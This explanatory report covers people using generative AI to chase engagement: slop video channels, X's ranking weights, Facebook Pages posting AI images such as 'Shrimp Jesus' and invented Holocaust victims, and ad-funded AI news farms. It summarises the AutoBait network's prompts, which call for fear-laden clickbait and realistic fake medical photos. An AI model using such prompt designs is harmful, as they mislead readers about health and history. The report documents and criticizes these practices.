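# Generative AI that optimizes for clicks, views and watch time: documented cases and their harms

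## How platforms measure, rank and pay for attention

Engagement optimization means making or choosing material to score well on a platform's audience measurements, such as clicks, views and watch time. Publishers and video makers did this long before generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, video or music from written instructions. Since 2023, people have used generative AI to make such material faster and in larger quantities for Facebook Pages, news sites, video channels and music services. Some developers have also trained language models directly on clicks or audience approval.

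NPR's *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views* (2025) profiles Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines. His YouTube channel follows an animated kitten and its father through brief, senseless mishaps. One clip ends with the father stuck in a pool of slime. Garilao makes the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with the video generator KlingAI and publishes one or two clips a day. By August 2025 the channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers and nearly 500 million views. He earned $9,000 in May, his best month, which is more than he expects to make in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. He attributes that month's earnings to adding "Italian brainrot" characters, AI-generated figures that were already popular online. YouTube pays the same whether he makes the videos mostly for entertainment, as Garilao says, or they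 exist "purely to be engaged with", as Adam Bumas of the newsletter Garbage Day thinks.

### AI slop

Some of Garilao's commenters call his clips "AI slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the online use of "slop" to anonymous forums of the 2010s, where people applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and uniform. People began using it for AI images once text-to-image generators appeared. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for very low-quality internet content, especially content created by AI.

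Scholars do not agree on what counts as slop. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, offer three typical features instead of a strict definition: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the same output would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. They treat slop as always AI-generated, which the dictionary definition does not require. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) adds that readers sometimes perceive human writing as slop and do not perceive all AI writing that way. Li and Banks, who studied how Reddit users talk about slop, include the audience's disagreement in their definition.

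Definitions of slop share a core of mass-produced, low-effort, AI-generated content, and the term has that meaning below unless a study sets its own. Garilao's kitten videos are a borderline case. Each clip takes an hour or two, far less than hand animation, but two clips a day is hardly mass production. Anyone counting slop on YouTube has to decide whether to include videos like his, and counts based on different decisions cannot be compared. Kommers et al. also classify fluent but empty work memos as slop, though these aren't made to attract clicks.

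### Engagement metrics

An engagement metric is any number a platform records about audience behaviour. The main ones include impressions (how many times a thumbnail or headline appears on someone's screen) and click-through rate (the share of people shown an item who click on it). After a click, platforms record views, watch time (how long people stayed) and retention (how much of the video they got through). They also count likes, comments, shares and return visits.

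Even the simplest measure, the view count, depends on a definition that the platform can change. On August 24, 2026, YouTube began counting a view from the first frame, including when a video autoplays because someone's cursor rests on the thumbnail. YouTube (2026) renamed the older, stricter count the "engaged view", which requires a click or watching past the initial seconds. In November, it loosened the public count again. Press Publish's *YouTube Changed What Counts as Views (Again)* (2026) reports that a statistical model now estimates how many people are in front of each television and adds them to the total.

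*YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reports that some creators feared the August change would bring a deluge of AI slop. There is some reason to doubt this, because YouTube says the change affected the public view count but not creators' earnings or the recommendation system. A producer gets a higher view count to show sponsors but no extra payment from YouTube. The change also means that YouTube view totals from late 2026 can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

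### Ranking by predicted engagement

A recommender is the system that decides which posts, videos or articles each user sees. Outsiders know most about the recommender at X, formerly Twitter, because the company published much of its code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, says this was the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula.

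*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the version of the code that X released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from other accounts. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would react to each post. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the last stage mixes in advertisements.

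X combines its predictions of what a user will do into a score and ranks posts by it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the score as *S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight X gives that action. In 2023, X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

Suppose the model predicts these reactions to two posts (the probabilities are invented):

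| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.435 | 0.18 |

With the 2023 weights, post B ranks higher because of its replies. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights kept their 2023 values, this change would put post A first, even though the posts and the audience are the same. The company sets the weights according to how much it judges each reaction to be worth.

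Li and Gao also point out that, in such a sum, enough of one reaction makes up for the lack of any other. A post that many people will like without reading can outrank one that a few would answer at length. In their simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage this gave low-credibility sources and sometimes increased it. Requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quotes reduced it more. These results come from a reconstruction of X's 2023 algorithm, not from an experiment on its users.

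Other platforms publish descriptions instead of code. Meta predicts, among other things, how likely a user is to comment on a post and whether the post will start a conversation. It adds predictions based on surveys about whether posts were "worth your time" and combines all the predictions into a relevance score. YouTube sorts its signals into appeal (whether people chose to watch), engagement (whether they kept watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it).

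These systems make followers much less necessary than they once were. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that the feed includes posts from Pages a user may not follow, selected by predicted interest or engagement. On YouTube, recommendations account for more viewing than subscriptions or search. A new account with no reputation can therefore reach a large audience if an item scores well, but its owner cannot look up how items are scored. Even at X, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, lists or settings that the company did not release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The practical way to find out what a recommender rewards is to post something and track how much engagement it gets.

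### Two routes to money

People make money from attention in two main ways. The older way is to run ads on their own website. The site's owner sells ad space, usually through an intermediary, and earns a small sum when an ad appears or a visitor clicks on it. Visitors come from search engines and social feeds. The owner's income depends mostly on the headline or image that gets them to open the page, since the ads load whether or not they find the article worth reading.

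The other route is a creator programme, in which the platform pays account holders according to views or similar metrics. YouTube's programme has over 3 million members. YouTube (2026) says it puts 30% of net revenue from its Premium service into a pool, divides the pool according to members' watch time and views, and pays creators 55% of the resulting share for long videos and 45% for Shorts, its short vertical clips. From February 2027, a channel will share in Shorts revenue only while it has at least 10 million qualifying Shorts views over the previous 90 days, which gives channels near the threshold a strong reason to publish more. TikTok also sets thresholds.

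Programmes of this kind have paid directly for AI slop. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated spam. The creators learned to make it from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. Because the platform can stop paying them, these producers depend on its rules in a way that website owners do not.

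### The cost of one more attempt

Platforms used these metrics and payments before generative AI, which lowered the cost of making content to compete for them. A language model can write an article, and an image model can make a picture, in seconds and for almost nothing. Video is also cheap, but it takes more time and money. Garilao spends an hour or two on each clip, and the Chinese company Zeelin told the *Financial Times* that its AI video costs 10% as much as filming human actors, a figure Gizmodo repeated.

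Producers can raise their chance of a hit by making more videos, even if the videos are no better. Suppose each video independently has a 1% chance of becoming a hit. Someone who makes one video a week has about a 41% chance of at least one hit in a year. Someone who makes 50 a week has nearly the same chance, 39%, every week. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, summarizes fieldwork that Jiaru Tang and colleagues did among makers of AI videos in China between 2023 and 2025. A typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. Low costs let them treat videos as "disposable experiments".

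YouTube tells creators that it judges each video on fresh performance data, so one flop need not limit a channel's reach, although frequent flops can hurt it over time. The Chinese producers run multiple accounts, which may reduce that effect.

### The feedback loop

Cheap attempts and quick measurements combine into a cycle:

1. **Generate.** The producer prompts a model for a batch of items, often variations on something that has already gone viral.
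2. **Publish.** The producer uploads the batch, and the recommender shows each item to some users.
3. **Measure.** The platform reports clicks, views, watch time and, for those in a creator programme, earnings.
4. **Repeat.** The producer drops the formats that failed and bases the next batch on those that scored well.

Tang and colleagues describe nearly this routine, in which the creators study existing hits, turn them into formulas and test an idea before mass-producing it. After enough rounds, the output can score well on the metric even if nobody involved has a theory of why it works.

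The selecting can happen in three places, and the word "autonomous" fits them to different degrees.

A person may read the engagement numbers and pick the next prompt, as Garilao and the Chinese creators do. The AI produces the material, but the person does the optimizing, so the system is not autonomous.

The recommender may do the selecting when an operator has automated production and nobody reviews the results. Software writes, renders and uploads hundreds of items, and the recommender shows a few of them to large audiences and the rest to almost no one. The items the public sees therefore fit the metric much better than the pipeline's output as a whole. But the pipeline does not improve, and the next batch will be the same mixture unless someone changes the prompts. If a script used the results to rewrite the prompts, the pipeline would adjust without a person, and it would be more accurate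 to call it autonomous.

Training a model on a metric such as clicks or approval changes the model itself. A developer adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output scores higher on that metric. The model then tends to produce higher-scoring output on the first draft, without anyone choosing among alternatives, though people still pick the metric and start the training.

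The eight cases fall at different points on this scale, and in some that look most automatic, a person reads the dashboard.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Platforms cannot observe how much value readers get, so they rely on proxies such as clicks, which they can count by the billion.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimize for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, when he wrote that seemingly dependable statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities tried to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Researchers have since distinguished several variants and modeled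 them formally.

YouTube has changed the measure behind its recommendations more than once. In a post on its recommendation system, YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click did not mean someone had watched. A viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights could click on one promising thumbnail after another and find only fans talking in their bedrooms. The company added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The drop shows that clicks were a poor measure of watching, but it does not establish that rewarding clicks had made misleading thumbnails more common, as Goodhart's law would predict. The post gives no figures on that.

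Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people stay up late watching things they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. It trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who had not responded. Those predictions are also a proxy, since someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, as the company points out. For news and information, YouTube lets human evaluators' judgments of quality override the engagement signals.

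## Facebook Pages that post AI-generated images

"Shrimp Jesus" is the nickname for a series of AI-generated pictures that repeatedly went viral on Facebook in early 2024. One shows Jesus under water with arms and a torso made of shrimp. Crab Jesus, Watermelon Jesus and Spaghetti Jesus also circulated. The pictures came from Facebook Pages, the public profiles that businesses, bands and hobbyists use to post to followers. The Page behind Shrimp Jesus had previously shared clickbait links to a content farm, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*. This was one of the first such cases that academics examined in detail.

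### The 125 Pages

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They first searched CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, for captions such as "Made it with my own hands" that recurred word for word on seemingly unrelated Pages. They then checked Pages linked to those they had already found, for example by shared posts or jointly owned groups. Other leads came from Facebook users who had complained about AI images and from the researchers' own Feeds.

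The researchers judged whether a picture was AI-generated by looking for mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, and for long runs of pictures in the style of one image generator. A Page might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then a few dozen plates of sushi.

In April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers, and some much larger Pages raised the mean to 146,681. Houses and cabins appeared on 43 Pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13.

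DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages into three categories:

- Spam Pages posted low-effort material at high frequency, and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or had signs of fake followers.
- Scam Pages deceived their followers, for example by selling fake products, claiming a false identity or taking over someone else's Page.
- "Other creators" posted AI images often and without saying so, but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

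The article does not report how many Pages fell into each category, so readers can't tell from it whether most operators were cheats or hobbyists. It also doesn't give an average posting rate, but 404 Media's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam* reported that hundreds of AI spam Pages were posting dozens of times a day.

The 125 Pages are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common AI images were on Facebook. The search relied on repeated captions and mangled hands, so it was more likely to miss Pages that didn't reuse captions, used AI sparingly or picked out the most convincing pictures. Nearly all the captions were in English, which DiResta and Goldstein attribute to their own language and location.

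### Reaching people who did not follow the Pages

The most successful picture in the study showed an ordinary-looking kitchen with small abnormalities in the stove knobs and cabinet handles. The picture, from a Page that had started out posting about cooking, received 40 million views and more than 1.9 million interactions, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

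Researchers know how many views that post received because Meta publishes view counts for the 20 most-viewed posts each quarter. For other posts they could see only reactions, comments and shares, so the total audience is uncertain. DiResta and Goldstein's published article reports hundreds of millions of "exposures" to the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory post about an earlier draft, which covered 120 Pages, instead reports hundreds of millions of interactions. That would imply a far larger audience, since most people who see a post do not interact with it.

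There is reasonable but indirect evidence that Facebook's Feed showed AI-generated images to people who had not asked for them. Meta reported that posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, but these figures cover all posts, not just AI images. DiResta and Goldstein began to see more AI images in their own Feeds after clicking on some for their research, although they followed none of the Pages. Two colleagues had seen such images before the investigation began.

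DiResta and Goldstein "suspect" that the ranking system promoted the pictures because people were likely to engage with them, but they had no access to ranking data and could not test this. Their explanation fits Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which lists among its predictions how likely a user is to scroll past a post instead of engaging with it. A strange picture may do well on that prediction because it makes people stop. But some of the Pages appeared to use fake accounts, so part of the engagement may not have come from ordinary viewers.

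### From tutorial to payment

Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, reported how people learned to make the pictures and what they earned. He describes a Hindi-language video in which an instructor, Gyan Abhishek, shows viral AI images, including one of a skeletal old man covered in insects. Abhishek says Indian audiences are very emotional and will like, comment on and share such a picture. He advises viewers to start a similar Page and earn money through the Performance bonus, a Meta scheme that paid for popular posts.

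Abhishek, a tutorial maker, says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that one picture with 700 likes must have earned $100, though at his own rate it would have earned $70. These figures are his claims, not Meta's published prices. He also discusses a Page called "Dream Home", which had 113,000 followers and posted houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. Most of its visitors came from abroad, mainly the United States, where views bring in more advertising money.

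Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* summarizes the rest of the process that Koebler found. Telegram channels supplied simple English prompts. People in countries including Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia entered them into tools such as Microsoft's AI Image Creator and posted dozens of pictures a day, often from multiple accounts. An account that posted consistently could get an invitation to the bonus scheme.

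Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars. On a podcast, one spammer showed an earnings page that listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. The interviewer said that people don't even make that much in a month.

It is not clear how many people made a living this way. The biggest earners are the most likely to show their earnings on a podcast, and people who sell guides have a reason to make the business look lucrative. Koebler tried the methods himself and flooded Facebook with AI slop, which confirms that the techniques worked but not that they were profitable for a typical user.

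### How copying could produce Shrimp Jesus

The feedback loop could lead to Shrimp Jesus without anyone planning it. In a hypothetical case, an operator posts 20 pictures, and the two most popular are a portrait of Jesus and a sculpture made of seafood. The operator's next batch combines them in several ways. Viewers ignore most of the results but share one, and other operators make versions of it with crabs or watermelons.

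The Stanford Internet Observatory similarly says that image generators appeal to spammers partly because spammers can use them to quickly "double down on wins". Abhishek told his students that more unusual pictures would get more engagement. People who find Shrimp Jesus ridiculous spread the picture when they share it, just as believers do.

One post in DiResta and Goldstein's study shows Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, above the caption "Made it with my own hands!" Many Pages had used the same caption under wood carvings, where it made sense. The operator probably reused a caption that had worked before without caring whether it fitted the image. The post still received 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

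Nobody has traced the origin of Shrimp Jesus. Someone may have typed the idea into an image generator as a joke, and the result happened to become popular. In that case, copying would explain the many variants that followed, but not the first image.

### How automated the Pages were

Koebler found both people making images manually on their phones and larger operations using automated software. The people on their phones optimized the images themselves. The larger operations' software could post hundreds of times a day, far more than anyone would review carefully, and Facebook's recommender played a larger role in selecting images.

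Neither arrangement appears to have been autonomous. The investigations do not describe a script that rewrote prompts based on how earlier posts performed, or an image model trained on engagement numbers the way Meta trained its ad-writing model.

Some operators were adapting to the recommender before image generators were easy to get. DiResta and Goldstein examined the posting history of several older spam Pages, including one called "Love God &God Love You". These Pages at first posted mostly links to outside websites, but later posted more often and switched to eye-catching AI images, which were easy to produce. The operators may have switched because they believed that the recommender favoured photos.

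### Ads, fake products and stolen Pages

Besides earning Meta's bonus, Pages could make money from the pictures by sending people to other websites. Spam Pages often put a link in the first comment under a post. One group of Pages that posted pictures of cabins and tiny homes linked to a site that supposedly offered building instructions. Other links led to content farms full of advertisements, some of which seemed to consist mainly of AI-written text.

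Scam Pages implied that they sold the objects in the pictures. Accounts that appeared to be fake, with recent creation dates and stolen profile photos, replied to interested commenters, offering products that did not exist or asking for personal information. DiResta and Goldstein observed these approaches but did not count how many people paid or how much they lost.

An existing audience was also valuable. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, and the old name was often about a completely different subject. "Life Nature" had been the Page of a touring band called Rock the Nation USA and had about 9,400 followers. It changed its name on December 29, 2023, and gained 328,900 followers between December 31 and January 6. Growth that fast suggests that many of the new followers were fake. The band lost its Page, and its booking agent told Koebler that someone had hacked it.

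### Viewers who took the pictures for real

Many captions asked for sympathy or praise. Various Pages posted pictures of cakes and their supposed bakers with the words "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks." Posts with that phrase received more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024. Under other pictures, commenters congratulated AI-generated children on AI-generated paintings.

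DiResta and Goldstein conclude that many users did not realize the pictures were synthetic. The comments support this, but they don't show what share of viewers were fooled, and the researchers did not survey viewers. Most viewers leave no comment, and someone may write "beautiful" under a picture without thinking about where it came from.

Some users posted warnings in the comments, including infographics about scams. A Page called "Love Baby" had apparently once belonged to a shop in Maryland. Its older reviews praised the shop, but in January 2024 a reviewer complained that the Page's contents were all AI-generated. Facebook labelled one viral picture as false information after the fact-checking organisation Congo Check investigated it, but dozens of similar pictures on other Pages had no label.

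### Invented Holocaust victims

In 2025 Meta began replacing the Performance bonus and two advertising schemes with a single programme called Content Monetization. Fortune (2025) reported that Facebook had invited one million creators to a trial version. The programme pays creators based on engagement, views and plays, and photos still qualify.

That summer, journalists found Pages using AI to invent Holocaust victims. CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes a photo of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle. The post identifies her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz, but no such victim existed.

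The BBC traced many of these images to a network of creators in Pakistan who worked together to make money from Facebook. Some history-themed Pages and groups posted more than 50 times a day. One account claimed to have earned $20,000 from Meta and other platforms, and another of its posts appeared to show 1.2 billion views in four months. The BBC could not verify anyone's earnings.

Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani creator, used the same Facebook groups but said he did not make Holocaust images. When the BBC first asked him about the Holocaust, he did not know what the word meant. He said a Page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to people in the UK, the US and Europe. He estimated that Western views were worth eight times as much as Asian ones, and said that history reliably attracted an audience.

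Chatbots also suggested subjects for posts, though people decided whether to use them. In one instructional video, a creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and its answers included the Holocaust. In 2026, a writer for Amateur Photographer asked ChatGPT which historical period was most profitable for Facebook content, and it named World War II.

These pictures did more specific damage than the earlier spam. The Auschwitz Memorial complained that accounts were stealing its posts and running them through AI models, which distorted historical details or invented victims. Its spokesperson, Pawel Sawicki, told the BBC that people had started to dismiss photographs on the Memorial's own Page as AI-generated. That is one institution's experience, and nobody has measured how common the reaction is. Robert Williams of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance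 said the images had saddened and confused survivors.

Some Pages have used the names of real people. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* found AI pictures that supposedly showed the survivor Eddie Jaku as a child. His son said they "look nothing like Dad".

After the Auschwitz Memorial reported the pictures, Meta replied that they did not violate its policies and would stay up, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. When the BBC asked about several accounts, Meta again said the images were allowed, but it removed the Pages and groups for spam and inauthentic behaviour after finding that they had broken its rules on impersonation or trading Pages. Many of the Pages the BBC found had previously posed as other organisations, including American fire departments. Posting the same pictures from an honestly named Page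 would apparently not have broken Meta's rules.

### Meta's position and its newer rules

In 2024 a Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encouraged creators to make high-quality content with AI tools, and that it acted against inauthentic engagement whether or not it involved AI. 404 Media also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has spoken of adding to the company's feeds "a whole new category of content" that AI generates or summarizes.

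Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, has defended letting the recommender decide how much AI-generated content people see. He told CNET that people who are interested in it will see more, and people who signal that they don't want it will see less (quoted in DeKraker, *Why AI Has Taken Over Your Facebook Feed*). But Li and Banks point to research in which users' attempts to signal that they weren't interested often seemed not to work. Chawla's answer also doesn't address people who like a picture because they think it is real.

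Since July 2025, Meta has suspended payments to accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's posts without permission or meaningful changes, and reduced the distribution of everything they share. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) says that in 2025 the company removed more than 20 million accounts impersonating large creators. The post defines original content as material that the owner of a profile or Page filmed or produced directly, and does not mention AI. The rules should cover reposting another Page's Shrimp Jesus image, but probably not generating a new one.

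Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* for the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, reports that the programme still rewards views and engagement even as AI-generated disinformation spreads, and that the truth comes out only after creators have earned their money.

On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its labelling rules to realistic AI-generated still images, the kind that DiResta and Goldstein had studied. It already required labels on realistic AI video and audio, but an earlier Meta help page exempted still images. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that Facebook will stop recommending a post when it detects that a required AI label is missing. The creator can add the label to make the post eligible for recommendation again, or ask for a review. Repeated violations lead to restrictions on the entire profile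 or Page.

The rule exempts pictures that are obviously unreal, so Shrimp Jesus probably would not need a label today, although the kitchen with 40 million views would. Enforcement will depend on how well Meta can detect AI images, and the company admits that it cannot label all of them. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how many fake veterans and faith healers are already on its platforms.

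Even if every Page followed the labelling rule, the business would largely continue. Adding the label does not itself reduce a post's reach, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). A labelled picture can still reach strangers through the Feed and, if its Page is in the payment programme, presumably earn money.

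## AI-written news sites funded by advertising

AI-written news sites use language models to generate articles or rewrite other outlets' reporting, and they earn money from advertising. Many look like ordinary local papers or business magazines, and some list journalists who do not exist. Their operators need Google and other companies to send them visitors, but they don't need a payment programme like Meta's.

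### From web address to advertisement

Some operators register web addresses that their previous owners have let lapse, because an old address may still have readers and a good standing with search engines. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) mentions one that had belonged to a financial blogger who died. Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three brothers, buys whole publications instead. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on its sites. The company said in 2025 that it had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily verify.

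The operator can then take subjects from other people's journalism. In early 2024 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving alerts for news sites he had never heard of. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that their articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of real journalists' work. Software can automate all of this by monitoring other outlets for new articles and passing each one to a language model. Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA* quotes the legal notice of a French local news site, in which the publisher admits that a program writes the articles and nobody reviews them before publication.

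These sites get visitors from search results, social media posts and news feeds. The main news feed is Google Discover, which suggests articles on people's phones even when they haven't searched for anything. Like Facebook's Feed, it can show readers a site they have never visited.

Most of the money comes from programmatic advertising, in which software sells each ad space by automatic auction:

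1. A visitor opens an article, and the site offers its empty ad spaces to an exchange, along with some information about the page and the visitor.
2. Buying software bids on behalf of advertisers, who have set a budget and described the audience they want.
3. The winning ad appears, usually before the visitor has noticed the gap. The site gets the price minus the intermediaries' fees.

A brand's ads can appear on a site without anyone at the brand choosing it or knowing that it exists. Advertisers can give their buying software a list of sites to avoid, but they have to find out which sites belong on it. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads* describes a Fortune 500 company whose head of media thought it had little exposure to "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads. Adalytics found that the company had spent more than $10 million on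 them. Such sites existed before generative AI, and many of them may have used human writers.

A site can publish a file called ads.txt that lists who is authorised to sell its ad space, so that buyers can check a seller. But even an accurate list is no evidence that the articles are good, and Mediaweek's *DoubleVerify flags over 100 cases of ‘ads.txt’ abuse, warns industry* reports that fraudsters have also manipulated the files to look legitimate. According to DoubleVerify, a company that checks where ads appear, one network of more than 200 mostly AI-generated sites used addresses such as espn24.co.uk.

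### What an article costs and earns

Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites that look like separate lifestyle blogs. It publishes slideshows rather than news, but earns its money from the same ad auctions as the news sites. Its costs are known because its operators left their code publicly readable. Each slide costs about 4 cents to generate, and the longest articles have 56 slides, so an article costs at most about $2.24. A slide can carry eight ads, which refresh every few seconds.

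The researchers do not report what AutoBait earned. Suppose the site receives 50 cents for every 1,000 ads shown, and a visitor looks at ten slides before leaving. Ten slides with eight ads each make 80 ads, which bring in 4 cents. The article pays for itself after 56 visits. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Ads per visit | Income per visit | Visits needed to recover $2.24 |
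|---|---|---|---|
| Ten slides, no refreshing | 80 | 4.0¢ | 56 |
| Every ad refreshes once | 160 | 8.0¢ | 28 |
| Half the spaces go unsold | 40 | 2.0¢ | 112 |
| Visitor leaves after three slides | 24 | 1.2¢ | 187 |

The format makes sense given these numbers, because a visitor who clicks through ten slides is worth more than three times as much as one who leaves after three.

The calculation leaves out hosting and the cost of attracting visitors. Some operators buy their traffic with cheap ads elsewhere. If each visitor cost 3 cents, the profit in the first row would fall to 1 cent a visit, and the operator in the third row would lose money on each visit.

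AutoBait's articles are cheap to produce, but the figures that Nagornov and colleagues give do not show that it made its operators rich. They call everything after the production cost "pure margin", and say that a network like this can make tens of thousands of pages a month and that AutoBait has generated tens of millions of ad impressions. Ten thousand articles of the maximum length would cost $22,400, while 50 million impressions at 50 cents per thousand would bring in $25,000. Shorter articles or better ad prices would make the business much more profitable.

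### The instructions AutoBait gave its models

AutoBait's prompts were in its sites' JavaScript, the code that a browser downloads with a page. The operators told a language model to act as an expert writer of clickbait lists. They changed only the title, the summary length and the number of slides for each article.

The operators told the model to give each slide a headline of four to seven words that described exactly what was happening, and offered "A mole with a funny shape" as one example. Below the headline came a paragraph of 50 to 70 words with a direct question to the reader, a hint of danger or relief, and a sense of urgency. The operators wanted fear, anger, shock or relief in every paragraph. They also told the model to put the most shocking material in the first five to ten slides, presumably to keep visitors clicking.

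A second prompt had the model turn each slide into a description for Flux 1.1 Pro, an image generator. The pictures had to look like candid phone photos. Any rash, mole or swelling mentioned in a slide had to fill at least 60% of the picture's width. By default, any person shown had to be a woman over 30 with messy hair and no smile. In the quiz prompts, the operators added that the pictures must not look AI-generated.

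An AutoBait article about skin cancer could present a fake photograph of a mole as a real warning sign. A reader might panic about a harmless mark, or ignore a dangerous one because it didn't match the picture. Nobody has documented this happening to an AutoBait reader, but the operators took no visible precautions against it.

PPC Land's *AutoBait exposed* (2026) points out that the prompt for articles never mentions factual accuracy or sources. The prompt for trivia quizzes does require accurate questions, but its instructions are contradictory. It requires 100 questions, each with its correct answer marked, but also exactly three correct-answer fields in total. The operators appear to have patched it until it worked well enough.

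Production was highly automated, but the prompts have no field for clicks or earnings from previous articles. They contain fixed advice about what keeps people reading, and every new article followed it. Results from earlier articles would have been most useful for choosing titles, but the published code does not show whether a person chose them, perhaps from a dashboard, or another program did.

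Nagornov and colleagues work for DoubleVerify, which sells a tool for keeping ads off AI slop sites. PPC Land notes that shareholders have sued the company over its statements about how well it detects bots. The prompts are the strongest evidence because the researchers published them in full. Outsiders can't check the estimate of tens of millions of impressions in the same way.

### NewsGuard's count

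The best-known count of AI-written news sites comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In May 2023 it reported 49 sites in seven languages. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* quotes the company as saying some published hundreds of articles a day. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* gives a later count of 966. By March 2026 the total had reached 3,006, and NewsGuard (2026) said it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

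If that pace had continued, the list would have had between 5,700 and 7,500 sites by December 2026. This extrapolation may be unreliable, because NewsGuard also said its count had "more than doubled" over the previous year, which requires an average of only about 125 new sites a month. Either operators had recently begun opening sites much faster, or NewsGuard had become better at finding them.

NewsGuard changed its method after the first count. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that NewsGuard's analysts first searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used a text classifier to check the sites. This caught operators who carelessly published a chatbot's error messages. In 2026 NewsGuard began using software from Pangram Labs, a maker of AI-text detectors, to look for sites with a substantial portion of AI-generated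 writing. Analysts review the results to remove false positives. Pangram's software can find sites that never published a telltale phrase, so part of the increase since 2023 probably consists of sites that the old method would have missed.

The definition is also less settled than the exact total suggests. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, list four criteria for what NewsGuard calls an AI content farm:

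- AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
- An average reader could assume that human journalists wrote it.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard's announcement of the Pangram system gives the same total of 3,006 but leaves out the second criterion, which concerns human oversight. Without that criterion, a site where an editor carefully checks undisclosed AI articles could count as a content farm. Oversight is hard to judge from outside, especially now that fewer articles contain obvious chatbot errors.

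Not all 3,006 sites on NewsGuard's list exist to sell ads. The company links 358 of them, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers. NewsGuard licenses the list to advertisers and technology companies, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large and urgent. That doesn't make the count wrong, but other researchers have to request the full list from the company to check it.

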